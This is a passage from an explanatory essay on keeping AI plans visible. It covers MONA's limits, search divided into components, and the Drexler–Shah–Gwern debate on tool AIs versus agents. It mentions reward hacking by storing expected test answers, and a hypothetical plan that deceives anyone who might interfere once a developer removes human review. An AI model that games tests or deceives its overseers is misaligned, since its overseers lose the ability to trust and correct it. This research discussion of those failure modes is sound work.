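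A MONA agent will almost always earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and it is unlikely to discover good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to the tests. For these reasons, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

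It is also uncertain how much MONA would reduce internal planning. A step in the language experiments is a complete response of many tokens, so the model could still choose a word to suit a later one. The overseer's judgements might also teach the model to look ahead, as the results of tree search did for Leela. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with short-sighted training can still behave in ways that work over a longer horizon. They measured their models' behaviour but didn't look for plans in the activations. MONA removes the reward for acting on a plan that the overseer wouldn't approve of.

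### A system can plan when its parts do not

A developer can divide Sokoban so that no part plans, although dividing it into single moves fails. One component lists the legal moves in a position, another works out the position that follows from a move, and a third checks whether every box is on a target. An ordinary program runs the starting position through these components, adds any new positions to a list, and does the same with each position on the list until it finds a solution or runs out of positions. Four boxes and a player can occupy an eight-by-eight board in at most about 38 million ways, so the program will eventually either solve the level or show that it is impossible.

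Each component passes the test and looks at most one move ahead. The system as a whole still plans, but it does so in the program that connects the components. Dividing the search therefore works, although dividing the solution did not. The plan is much easier to inspect than one inside a network, because the program can print every line of play it has considered.

This method isn't practical for chess, which has too many positions. A chess program has to stop searching at some point and use a component to estimate how promising the position is, and the best estimate depends on what would happen next. The full Leela engine works this way, and its network still looks ahead. Moving the search outside a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will stop planning, at least when training rewards it for anticipating the search's results.

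Shah and the commenters on Shah's summary debated whether a collection of limited services could pursue long-term goals. Shah imagined one service that thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and another that carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Shah at first thought that the combination would have no reason to seek resources or protect itself. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. Within its hour, the first service could still produce a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might interfere, and the second would carry it out. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Wei Dai imagined a hurried developer who had removed that safeguard and had the planner write directly for machines.

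Shah conceded the point and suggested that the dangerous subgoals would now be "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. Shah expected this to make them easier to find and correct, and could imagine such checks becoming standard practice. Wei Dai found the answer hard to follow and asked whether this was an important point that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was important and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to persuade everyone.

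Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* treats medical research as many separate jobs, such as running experiments and allocating funds, with people overseeing the important decisions. This reduces the danger, but it leaves much of the long-term planning to people. Drexler adds that a group of AI systems need not behave like one agent, since some can compete with others or criticise their proposals. But he also warns that linked systems could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and calls for more research on how to prevent it.

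The two sides are partly answering different questions. A system that writes its plans down and passes them between simple components is a real improvement if the concern is hidden plans inside a network. But a plan spread over a thousand components can do as much harm in the world as a plan in one, unless someone reads it and can stop it.

### The pressure to join the parts

A safe way of dividing work won't last if undivided systems do the work better. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour systems that act for themselves over "tool" AIs, which give people information and leave the actions to them. Tool AIs can still plan, as a navigation app does when it compares many routes before recommending one. But the argument matters here because a person who approves each action is one of the boundaries that keep a divided system's plans visible.

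Part of Gwern's case is economic. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its speed. A competitor that removes the supervisor doesn't have this limit. As the AI improves, the supervisor may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

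Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to consult outside sources. An agent can always behave as a tool by declining to act, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also leaves out the possibility that one service could choose training data or tools for another, which would give a divided system some of the same advantages.

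Ngo and Shah expect similar pressure on the boundaries between services. Ngo points out that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so giving each service its own copy may be wasteful. Both note that networks that learn a whole task have often outperformed systems whose stages were designed by people. Ngo thinks Drexler's services will be uncompetitive because they depend on stages that people can understand. Shah expects divided systems to arrive first, because they need less computation, and a single general system to overtake them later at most tasks.

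Drexler replies that speed matters only for some decisions. Missile defence and high-speed trading leave no time for a person to approve each action, but governments and companies develop strategies over months or years. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could just as well suggest several excellent options, and the people in charge would have good reasons to keep the final choice. This is more convincing for large decisions than for the many small ones in between, where checking each step would be more trouble than the occasional mistake.

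Multi-agent systems built from language models provide some evidence on this question. Meyerson and colleagues report that companies have begun to divide work among small specialised models because this is cheaper and more reliable. In their own experiment, dividing the job was the better commercial choice. GPT-4.1-mini made single moves about as accurately as some more advanced reasoning models, and they estimated that using it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The job needed over a million calls, so a more expensive model would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake.

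That advantage depended on having a procedure that made every step easy. The multiplication system had to find its own splits, but good ways to split multiplication are well known and easy to check. Neither experiment shows whether a divided system can compete on a job that nobody yet knows how to divide. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split into such small steps, or whether finding the split would take too much computation.
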